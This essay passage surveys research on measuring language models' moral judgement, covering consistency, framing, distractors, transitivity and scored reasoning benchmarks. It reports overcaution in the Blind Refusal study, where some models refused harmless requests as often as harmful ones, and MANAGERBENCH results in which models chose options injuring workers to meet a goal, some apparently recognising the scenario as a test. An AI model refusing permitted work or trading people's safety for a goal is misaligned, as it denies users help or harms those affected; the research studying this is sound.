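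Another reason for caution is that Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, and some of that disagreement was probably chance. Chance disagreement tends to shrink when measured again, with or without thinking. If thinking had reduced disagreement about these scenarios and not affected the other 79, overall alpha would have risen to roughly 0.84. It hardly changed, so the models must have started to disagree about some scenarios on which they had been unanimous.

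Claude also thought far less than Qwen, using an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer compared with Qwen's 2,639, so Claude's answers may have been stable only because it had barely started to think. Madur wrote the scenarios himself and collected no human judgements of them. Five models that learned from similar text could agree with one another and all differ from people. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since the experiment.

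### Rating harm and choosing it

Agreement about vignettes does not show what a model would do. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, found a related inconsistency between the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in a questionnaire and their judgements of concrete violations. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), in *MANAGERBENCH*, compared models' judgements with their choices. Their test gives a model the role of a manager with a goal, such as increasing a farm's crop yield. One option achieves the goal but harms people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers. The other is safe but less effective.

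The scenarios make the harmful option tempting. The harm is statistically small and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the system may be replaced if it fails. In a parallel set of scenarios, the effective option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A sensible manager should choose that option, so these scenarios show whether a model avoids harm to people in particular or avoids anything that sounds harmful.

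Simhi and colleagues also asked people and models to rate which option was more harmful to humans, with 1 meaning that the effective option was much more harmful and 4 being neutral.

| | Harm rating, people at risk | Chose the safe option, people at risk | Chose the effective option, only objects at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.14 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.07 | 7% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.52 | 21% | 97% |
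| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 1.83 | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 96% | 13% |

Every model rated the effective option as more harmful when people were at risk, and as roughly neutral when only objects were. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models which chose the harmful option could recognise the harm but gave too little priority to avoiding it. Some models acknowledged in their answers that the option they were choosing was harmful. Harm ratings were a very poor guide to which models would avoid harm. Qwen3 8B gave the most severe ratings of all and almost always chose the harmful option, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest and almost always avoided it.

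Claude also protected the furniture in most cases, which makes its record less impressive. GPT-5 did the same to a lesser extent. This may be because both models tend to avoid any option described as damaging, although that tendency would still have kept the workers safe.

Choices were also much easier to change than one would hope. When the researchers added the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters", Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of safe choices fell from 56 per cent to below 1 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 44 to 9 per cent. GPT-5's fell from 87 to 76 per cent and Claude's from 96 to 90. Because the instruction was to ignore other considerations, the drops partly measure obedience. But an employee who harmed the workers by following such an instruction would still be blamed.

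The comparison with people is incomplete because the 25 human annotators rated the harm and realism of the scenarios but did not say what they would choose. Real managers sometimes accept small risks to workers for large gains, and people under the same pressure might not have done much better than some of the models. The harm ratings are averages over many scenarios, so they don't show that models and people agreed about each one. Some models' answers suggested that they recognised the situation as a test, so their choices may not predict what they would do on a real farm. Simhi and colleagues ran the test in August and September 2025, and newer versions of most of these models now exist.

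More fundamentally, a model can judge an option more harmful without judging it wrong. Building a motorway harms more people than leaving a field empty, yet most of us think it can be permissible. A model that chose the higher crop yield may have considered the injuries bad but permissible. If so, it acted consistently with its moral judgement, and the fault lay in that judgement. To find out, researchers would have to ask each model whether the harmful option was permissible, then count how often it chose an option it had called forbidden.

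## Tests that change the case and watch the judgement

Haas and colleagues distinguished moral competence from moral performance in *Nature*. They recommend testing language models by changing some details that matter to a case and some that don't, and they describe three problems such tests must overcome.

The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without responding to the relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter, models have in effect memorised the moral tests that experts wrote for people and the commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that are new to every model and make it hard to guess the answer the questioner expects. Their example involves artificial insemination that makes a father his child's half-brother. This can happen if a man donates sperm to his infertile son and the son's wife, because the son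 and the baby then have the same biological father. A model that matched the story to the nearest familiar one might condemn it as incest, although no relatives have had sex. They also propose confirmatory tests to look for positive evidence that a model responds to the right considerations.

Moral multidimensionality means that the rightness of an act depends on many considerations, whose importance varies with context. Each test question should therefore contain several details that researchers can swap, some morally relevant and others not. Researchers should also repeat each scenario in different words and formats, because these changes alone can alter a model's answer. In one case that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they answered briefly in their own words or picked from a list.

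The remaining problem is moral pluralism, which means that communities disagree about which considerations matter. Better test questions can't solve it, because someone still has to decide which changes to a case should affect the verdict.

### A case with both kinds of change

Suppose Lena takes her flatmate's car without asking, drives across town and brings it back an hour later. Most people would probably call this wrong, though not very wrong. A researcher can then change the story or the question.

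| Change | What a competent judge does |
|---|---|
| The flatmate had told Lena to use the car whenever she liked | Withdraws the verdict |
| Lena was driving a choking neighbour to hospital | Accepts a justification |
| Lena mistook the car for the identical one she had hired | Treats it as an accident |
| Lena scraped a parked car and told nobody | Judges her more harshly |
| The car is blue instead of red | Keeps the verdict |
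| The story opens with a sad paragraph about a stranger's dog | Keeps the verdict |
| The options "wrong" and "not wrong" swap places | Keeps the verdict |
| The question is "Was it all right?" instead of "Was it wrong?" | Keeps the verdict, so "yes" becomes "no" |

A judge has to do well on both the relevant and the irrelevant changes in the table. Let R be the share of relevant changes that alter the verdict in the right direction, and I the share of irrelevant changes that alter it at all. A competent judge has an R near 1 and an I near 0. Someone who condemned every act equally would have an R and an I of 0, so an experiment with only irrelevant changes could not distinguish them from a competent judge. Researchers also need to know how often a model changes its verdict when they present the same case again.

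Even a high R and a low I would not prove that the model accepts the considerations as its own reasons, because it could have just learned which facts other people respond to.

### Wording and the order of options

The preference for inaction that PsyPost described comes from four studies in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The first study compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when a dilemma set self-interest against the greater good, and they endorsed doing nothing more often than people when it set overall consequences against moral rules.

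In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so reversing the question could reverse their advice. People did not have this bias.

An experimenter can separate the two biases by asking about the same action in two ways. Suppose a model considers Lena's emergency. When asked "Should Lena take the car?", it answers "yes" 30 per cent of the time. When asked "Should Lena leave the car where it is?", it answers "no", which also endorses taking the car, 60 per cent of the time. On average it endorses taking the car 45 per cent of the time, and the wording moves that figure 15 points in either direction, which measures the model's preference for "no". If people endorse taking the car 55 per cent of the time under both wordings, the model's average is 10 points lower than theirs, which measures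 its extra reluctance to act.

Only the preference for "no" is plainly a mistake. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that strongly favours inaction may be expressing a moral opinion, although one more extreme than most people's. Cheung and colleagues found that models showed both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and PsyPost reports that people showed neither. A comparison of models with and without the further training that makes them chatbots suggested that this training causes the biases.

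Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes an experiment with self-driving-car dilemmas in which an even smaller change, labelling the options with letters instead of numbers, could lead a model to choose differently. The labels have no bearing on which option is morally right.

### Distracting material

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added emotional but morally irrelevant material to cases from three existing benchmarks and found that it could shift models' judgements. The similar disgust experiments on people found little reliable effect on moral judgement. Models may therefore be easier to distract than people, although nobody has shown this with the same material. Shaw and colleagues did not vary the strength, number or position of the distractors, and they acknowledge that people can disagree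 about what is morally irrelevant.

Lazar's research group got a more favourable result. They generated over 4,000 cases covering a range of moral concerns and areas of life, from intimate relationships to public affairs, and kept the best 1,000. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then added distractors and asked again. The distractors included a surrounding chat transcript, diversions taken from recent work on the subject, and irrelevant details like those that had worsened models' analyses in an earlier study by Kilov and colleagues.

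The lists stayed largely the same. Lazar writes that the problem of picking out relevant features in written vignettes "basically seems solved", but he acknowledges that the test may be too easy to reveal differences between good models. The distractors did, however, completely confuse a very small model.

These results are compatible because Shaw and colleagues measured judgements, while Lazar's group measured lists of features. A model could list the flatmate's lack of consent both times and still judge Lena more harshly after reading about the dog. People who are busy with a second task likewise recognise accidents but condemn them more severely. Asking for a list may also help a model ignore distractions by directing it to the facts that matter. Researchers could settle the question by collecting a list and a verdict from the same model on the same cases.

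### Retelling the story

Users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" describe their own conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 of these posts and used a language model to rewrite each one in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that the central conflict was intact in all of them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged the posts, blaming the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or giving no verdict.

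To find out how much the models varied on their own, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each one 15 times about 200 of the original posts and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. If one verdict in 15 differs from the rest, the result is about 0.15. DeepSeek averaged 0.157 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, so both were fairly consistent, especially GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked about every post three times, the models' verdicts varied on between 4 and 13 per cent of posts.

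Surface edits, such as changing the weather or adding a trivial sentence, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is hardly more than chance variation. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. One version kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?" In the other, a neutral narrator described "the main person".

Point of view is less clearly irrelevant to a moral judgement than the weather is. A judge who hears about a quarrel from someone involved can reasonably suspect a one-sided account, and should trust a neutral narrator more. The rewriting also removed the forum's vocabulary, so the models may have changed their verdicts partly because they were no longer imitating the forum's users.

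Some of the other changes were relevant on most theories of blame. When the narrator added, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", the models blamed the narrator more, and a person might too, because a history of overreacting is evidence about what happened this time. The models also often blamed the narrator more for adding, "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which is harder to justify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that people who present themselves skilfully will get better verdicts than those who don't.

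The format of the task made the largest difference. Two formats required the model to give one of the standard verdicts but arranged the instructions and the answer differently, and they produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. A third format gave the model the story and let it answer freely. All three formats produced the same verdict in only 35.7 per cent of cases.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Another model sorted the free answers into the five verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66 per cent of a sample, so some of the disagreement may come from the sorting. The researchers also chose equal numbers of cases for each of the four verdicts that assign or withhold blame. As a result, a large share of the cases were conflicts in which nobody was at fault, where verdicts were least stable.

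### Pressure from experts and majorities

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models respond differently when told that experts or most people favour the right answer than when told that they favour the wrong one. They used factual and moral questions with two options each, and gave the models no argument for the favoured option.

The study measured two rates. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects under helpful pressure. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially right answers that it abandons under misleading pressure. The compliance asymmetry, A, is BCR divided by HCR. It is above 1 if the model yields more readily when its initial answer was wrong.

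| | Right before any pressure | HCR | BCR | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models, factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Average of nine models, moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, factual | 84.7% | 6.4% | 20.9% | 3.26 |
| GPT-4o, moral | 48.6% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 1.17 |

Each average for A is the mean of the nine models' individual ratios, so it differs from the average BCR divided by the average HCR. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can use the direction of pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

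The first column of the table casts doubt on this. Each of the two options was right half the time, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the moral questions, all nine models scored between 47.9 and 53.4 per cent. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its matching and non-matching answers don't differ on average, so it should abandon both at the same rate. A would then equal 1 however well or badly the model handles pressure.

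The models' low scores are also strange. In Dillion and colleagues' study, the judgements of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B closely matched people's, yet here the models scored 47.9 and 49.7 per cent. The questions may have been unusually difficult, or something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted them into pairs of options. Until someone explains the low scores, the experiment can't establish that models are insensitive to the direction of moral pressure.

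When told that others disagreed, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68 per cent of its moral answers that had matched the benchmark, while GPT-4o abandoned 13 per cent. The models yielded more to both helpful and misleading pressure when asked to reason first, and less to both when told to judge independently.

### Changes that should alter the judgement

Most of these experiments look for changes of verdict that shouldn't happen, but in *Blind Refusal* (2026), Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar looked for ones that should. They asked models for help getting round a rule, and varied whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. For example, a tenant might want to evade a landlord's ban on overnight guests, or a ban on propping open the fire doors.

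The researchers began with real requests from online forums, then generated more to cover different institutions, defects in rules and grounds for an exception. They made sure helping with these requests would harm nobody. For comparison, they included requests that a model would clearly be right to refuse.

OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with many of both, including obviously harmful ones. Neither distinguished the two kinds well, but GPT would have looked good in a test of only harmful requests, as Grok would have in a test of only harmless ones. Gemini and Claude distinguished them better, but every model enforced some rules without good reason. Lazar attributes this to the models' training in obeying rules rather than to a lack of ability. He thinks that teaching models to follow the rules that apply to them also makes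 them enforce rules on their users.

A refusal doesn't show how a model judged the rule. The model might recognise that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help, just as some models in Simhi and colleagues' management test recognised a harm and chose it anyway. The model also can't check whether the tenant is telling the truth about the landlord. To learn whether the models failed to recognise bad rules or recognised them and refused anyway, researchers would have to ask each model separately whether the rule deserved to be followed.

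Other researchers have changed how many lives are at stake. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models dilemmas in which an action would save some people and sacrifice others, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. The models received each dilemma in one of three forms: as text, as an image, or as a caption the model had written for the image.

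With text, most models became more likely to act as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting, for example, rose from about 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. Captions mostly produced the same pattern as text, so the extra detail in the pictures can't explain the difference. The models could also read the words in the images accurately.

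Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something like intuition in the models, but their experiment measured only the models' choices, which could have several causes. Ignoring the ratio can also be justified in some cases. In half of the dilemma variants, the harm was a means to the end, and someone who thinks it is forbidden to use a person this way should refuse whether it would save one life or ten. But no moral view can easily justify weighing the numbers in a written dilemma and ignoring them when the same dilemma appears in a picture.

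### Do a model's choices fit a ranking?

A model could respond sensibly to every change in Lena's case and still make judgements that don't fit together. Consistent judgements must be transitive, which means that if act A is worse than act B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to choose a military target. Striking A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site.

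Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If u measures how wrong each strike is, these judgements require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The model might give a persuasive reason for each choice, but it can't have reached all three by comparing how wrong the strikes are.

Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4. They gave each model short descriptions of violations and asked which of two was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

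Since a model may prefer each option with some probability, the researchers had to decide what counts as a transitive pattern. They used three criteria:

- **Single ranking:** one ranking exists such that, for every pair, the model follows it at least half the time. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this criterion.
- **Strict:** the model follows the ranking at least nine times in ten for every pair. Only eight sets met this, six of them GPT-5.2's.
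- **Mixture:** the model behaves as if it picks a ranking at random from several, each of them transitive. Thirteen sets met this.

A set of preferences can fit a single ranking and still fail the mixture criterion. If A is worse than B in 90 per cent of the rankings, and B is worse than C in 90 per cent, then A must be worse than C in at least 80 per cent. A model that judged A worse than C only 60 per cent of the time would fail, even though its preferences fit the ranking A, B, C from worst to best.

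Seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair, the choices would fit a ranking with a probability of 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24 per cent. The models' choices fit one 60 per cent of the time, so they had a lot of structure, even if most of the models' preferences were weak.

The order of presentation is a more serious problem. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or which choices were intransitive. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad. The 26 include small changes, such as two neighbouring violations swapping places, which can easily happen when preferences are weak. By a less demanding measure, order mattered in eight of the 30 comparisons, where it changed whether the choices fitted any single ranking.

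Most of these problems disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then met the single-ranking and mixture criteria, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people in an earlier study had. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small invented example shows how this can happen.

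| | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | None |
| Set 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | B, A, C |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A, B, C |

Averaging removes the cycle in set 1 and produces a ranking that the model never followed. It is fair to average two orders of the same pair, since this may remove the influence of presentation order and reveal the model's real preferences. The case for averaging across levels of severity is weaker, because a model may sensibly think a vicious betrayal worse than a slight physical harm.

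The researchers recorded the models' answers before any reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason first. Transitivity is also only a minimum requirement, because a model that ranked acts by the length of their descriptions would be transitive too.

*Incoherent Values?*, by Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Lazar, tests coherence with a different method. The researchers took statements describing an outcome and wrote seven versions of each, each better than the last. The versions might range from planting ten trees to planting ten million. The models put them in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time.

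Models then chose between each step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half of the trials. If a model chooses planting a thousand trees over some other outcome half the time, it should choose planting ten thousand over that outcome at least as often. Lazar describes the score as the share of cases that violated this pattern, but he treats higher scores as better, so it must be the share that followed it. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, and GLM 4.5 Base, a model without assistant training, scored 10 per cent.

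If a model's true rates for two neighbouring steps were 50 and 55 per cent, chance would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time with 20 trials of each. A strict count would therefore make a coherent model look less coherent than it is. Lazar reports that models were more coherent about statements close to the subject matter of their assistant training. He suspects that the character they acquire in this training does not extend far beyond it, but his group has not yet tested this.

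### What standard is fair?

People are not perfectly consistent either. Wasson and colleagues point out that order and framing can reverse people's moral choices, and Kneer and Machery's participants treated an unlucky mother differently when they could compare her with a lucky one. But people's moral judgements appear to be transitive once researchers allow for some randomness in their answers.

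A researcher who claims that a model is less competent than people has to test people on the same changes. Cheung and colleagues did this, and could therefore show that only the models had the preference for "no". The retold Reddit posts were not given to human readers, so we can't tell whether a change of verdict in a quarter of cases is unusual. Some people would surely respond to the point of view too.

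Lazar thinks matching people is not enough. Other people and institutions hold us to account when we are inconsistent, and he sees no reason to limit our ambitions for machines to what humans achieve. A single model may also advise millions of users, so a preference for "no" would push all their decisions in the same direction.

Chomsky's warning about speakers' mistakes applies here too, because a model swayed by the order of two options may still be able to compare the acts. If its choices become coherent when researchers balance the order, the order was probably interfering with a real ability; otherwise, it is harder to believe the model has that ability. But a user who asks once gets one answer in one order, so averages across both orders are a poor guide to how far to rely on a model's advice.

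The standard also depends on the community, as the problem of pluralism implies. In a household where everyone shares everything, Lena needs no permission to take the car, so a model that ignored the flatmate's consent would judge correctly by the household's norms. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require a joint global effort.

Wasson and colleagues add that different uses need different kinds of consistency. A model that serves people with many moral outlooks might reasonably draw on several rankings, which the mixture criterion measures. A hospital that follows a fixed protocol would want one ranking, applied almost every time. GPT-5.2 met the strict criterion in six of its 12 sets and the mixture criterion in five, and no other model did better on either.

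## Scoring the reasons given as well as the verdict

Kilov and colleagues argue that a model can match people's moral verdicts without reasoning well about morality. They compare it to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions, which would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. Verdicts are also easy to get right by luck, because many questions have only two possible answers. Since reasonable people disagree about hard cases, a model whose verdict differs from the majority's may have reasoned better than the majority.

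Researchers can learn more if they also ask for reasons and score them. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 68 of the 69 papers evaluated verdicts, but only 33 also had models justify them, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

### Interviews and questionnaires for people

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In the 1950s, Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and the chemist who discovered the only drug that might save her charges more than Heinz can pay. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug and keeps asking why. Scorers ignore the yes or no and assign the reasons to one of six stages. Someone at the lowest stage might say Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. People at the middle stages appeal to what others expect of them or to the law, and those at the highest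 to principles any fair society would have to respect.

The interview needs trained scorers and favours articulate people, because someone who can recognise a good argument but not produce one gets a low score. Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's stages, which he had developed by studying boys, ranked concern for relationships below abstract justice.

In the 1970s, James Rest replaced the interview with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. Participants read a dilemma and twelve statements about what might matter in it, rate how important each one is, and rank the top four. The main score is the share of ranking points that goes to statements from Kohlberg's highest stages. Rest also included a few impressive-sounding but meaningless statements to catch people who choose statements for how they sound.

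Lind wanted to know whether people judge arguments by their quality even when the arguments oppose their own opinion. His Moral Competence Test presents 24 arguments about what the doctor and the two workers did, half of them for and half against, with each of Kohlberg's six stages equally represented. Participants rate each argument from −4 (reject completely) to +4 (accept completely). The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the quality of the arguments explains:

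C = 100 × (variation between quality levels ÷ total variation)

Suppose Ana and Ben both approve of what the doctor did, and rate only six arguments about it.

| Quality of argument | Ana, for | Ana, against | Ben, for | Ben, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| Middle | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| High | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

1. Both people's ratings average 0, so the total variation is the sum of the squared ratings. For Ana this is 4 + 16 + 1 + 1 + 16 + 4 = 42.
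2. Ana's average ratings for low, middle and high quality are −3, 0 and 3. Replacing each rating with the average for its level and squaring gives 9 + 9 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 9 = 36.
3. Her C-score is 100 × 36/42 ≈ 86.
4. Ben's total variation is 58, but his averages for the three levels are only −1, 0 and 1, which gives 4. His C-score is 100 × 4/58 ≈ 7.

Ben accepts every argument on his own side, while Ana accepts a good argument against her opinion and rejects a bad one for it.

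If Ana reversed the sign of every rating, so that she liked the worst arguments best, her C-score would still be 86. People rarely do this, but we can't assume that machines rarely do. Her score would also stay the same if she halved every rating, so it doesn't show how strongly she feels about the arguments. The ranking of arguments by quality comes from Kohlberg's stages, so anyone who rejects the stages has reason to reject the score. A low score is not always a fault, since Ben may have thought carefully about mercy killing and have good grounds for rejecting even sophisticated arguments against it. The test also uses only two dilemmas, which is a narrow basis for measuring a general capacity.

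Snoswell and colleagues cite studies that gave earlier language models the Defining Issues Test or assessed their justifications using Kohlberg's stages.

### Five parts of a moral analysis

Ranking reasons by stage requires a theory of which reasons are better. Kilov and colleagues instead divided moral analysis into five tasks and let ordinary people judge how well a writer had done each:

- identify the morally relevant features of a case;
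- weigh them, by dividing 100 points among them;
- explain why each one matters;
- combine the reasons into an overall judgement;
- say what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of non-experts analysed twelve published vignettes. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and said which writer had done each task better. The questions called both writers "participants" and did not reveal that some were machines.

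The researchers converted these choices into a strength score, β, for each writer. In the statistical model they used, the chance that a rater prefers A's answer to B's is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βA − βB)).

With β set at 0 for the non-experts, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features, so raters would prefer its answer to a non-expert's about 58 per cent of the time.

The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. They added a group of professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters.

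| Task | Published cases: models that differed significantly from non-experts | New, noisy cases: models that differed significantly from non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | None |
| Reaching a judgement | 1 better | None |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest. Its β for identifying features went from 0.14 to −0.35, so raters would prefer its answer over the human one about 41 per cent of the time.

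Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy vignettes make models look better than they are, because the writer has already picked out what matters. This is plausible, but the new cases were noisier than the old ones and also could not have been in the models' training data. Adding noise to familiar cases, or removing it from new ones, would show which difference lowered the scores. Lazar's group later found that distractors barely changed which features newer models listed, so either models have improved or noise was not the main cause.

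The human standard was also higher than it sounds, because the researchers kept only the best of four to six people's answers to each published case but used each model's first answer. They chose the human answers to the new cases in a similar way. A model that lost to the non-experts may therefore still have written a better analysis than most people would.

Each experiment used only twelve cases, all about personal relationships. Having hundreds of raters makes the comparison of these answers more precise but doesn't make the cases more representative. The raters also disagreed fairly often. On average, 72 to 73 per cent of them chose the more popular answer in a pair, whereas if about ten people chose by tossing coins, the average majority would be roughly 62 per cent. The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any task. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help much with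 everyday conflicts, or perhaps raters without that training don't notice what it adds.

### Philosophers' criteria and an automated judge

Researchers can avoid relying on a rater's overall impression by writing down in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write such criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system must itself decide what to do. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. They cover identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations logically, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harmful advice.

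Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer earns credit by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a negative one, so its score is in effect

100 × (weight of the criteria it earned credit for ÷ total weight),

with minus signs ignored. Suppose a dilemma had only four criteria, with weights of +3, +2, +1 and −3. An answer that met the first two, missed the third and avoided the fourth would score 100 × (3 + 2 + 3)/9 ≈ 89. A blank page would score 33 for avoiding the fourth. In the real benchmark, negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, so silence earns much less.

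Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, does the marking. It receives the answer and one criterion at a time, and replies yes or no. To check it, the researchers had experts mark three models' answers to 100 dilemmas, and compared 7,176 of the experts' decisions with its own. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's yeses that were correct) and recall (the share of true yeses it found). GPT-oss-120b scored 76 out of 100 in its worst category. The best candidate scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much to run. A judge with this score makes many mistakes on single criteria. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of decisions, but a consistent preference for one model's phrasing would still skew the results.

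Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the intermediate reasoning that models write before they answer, or a summary of it where the developer withholds the original. On average, this reasoning satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm, 53 per cent of those about identifying considerations, and 48 per cent of those about integrating them logically. Scores barely correlated with performance in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. In several model families, the smaller models scored higher than the largest, probably because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in most families.

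Philosophers also wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. High-quality essays that reached opposite conclusions scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the criteria did not favour one verdict. Because even these essays scored well below 1, a model can miss many of the criteria without reasoning worse than an expert.

### Asking models to write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underestimates models because an answer to a dilemma need not mention everything relevant. A friend who advises you against a dishonest plan may give the two decisive reasons and leave out twenty others she could have named. So they gave models the philosophers' task of writing at least 20 criteria for judging an analysis of each dilemma. The automated judge then counted how many of the philosophers' criteria made the same point as one in the model's list.

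| Model | Score of its open answer | Human criteria captured by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

The first three were among the leading models at release. The other four are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

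Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the human criteria. Under the philosophers' instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but many criteria required one particular argument. For instance, one required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves a therapist "with an unclear path forward". GPT-5.4 flagged such criteria and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its work. Together they changed 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

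Some of the original criteria seem too strict. In one dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college and considers buying a letter online to certify the dog as an emotional support animal. A philosopher's criterion required the answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room would be suitable and humane for the dog. The judge decided that GPT-5.4's answer did not meet this criterion but did meet a model-written one about the dog's welfare and living conditions.

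But making a test easier also raises scores. Five models that met between 52 and 59 per cent of the faulty criteria met 94 to 97 per cent of them after the rewrite. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, met more of the rewritten positive criteria than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Criteria that nearly every answer meets can't distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Chiu and colleagues had philosophers write deliberately poor and middling essays as well as good ones. Marking all of these with the rewritten criteria would show whether the good essays still score higher.

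The results for small models raise a similar doubt about the lists. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open answers scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results to show that even these models have plenty of moral knowledge, which may be true. But a measure of moral competence that hardly separates LLaMA from Gemini may mostly measure something they share, such as the ability to list many things that usually matter.

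Longer lists could score higher simply because of their length. If each item had an 8 per cent chance of matching a given human criterion, independently of the others, a list of n items would capture that criterion with probability 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is 81 per cent for 20 items and 89 per cent for 27. Real items are not independent, but longer lists still have more chances to match, and nothing is deducted for items that match no human criterion. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, Gemini's lists averaged about 23 criteria, Claude's 28 and GPT-5.4's 36. Gemini also captured the least of the three.

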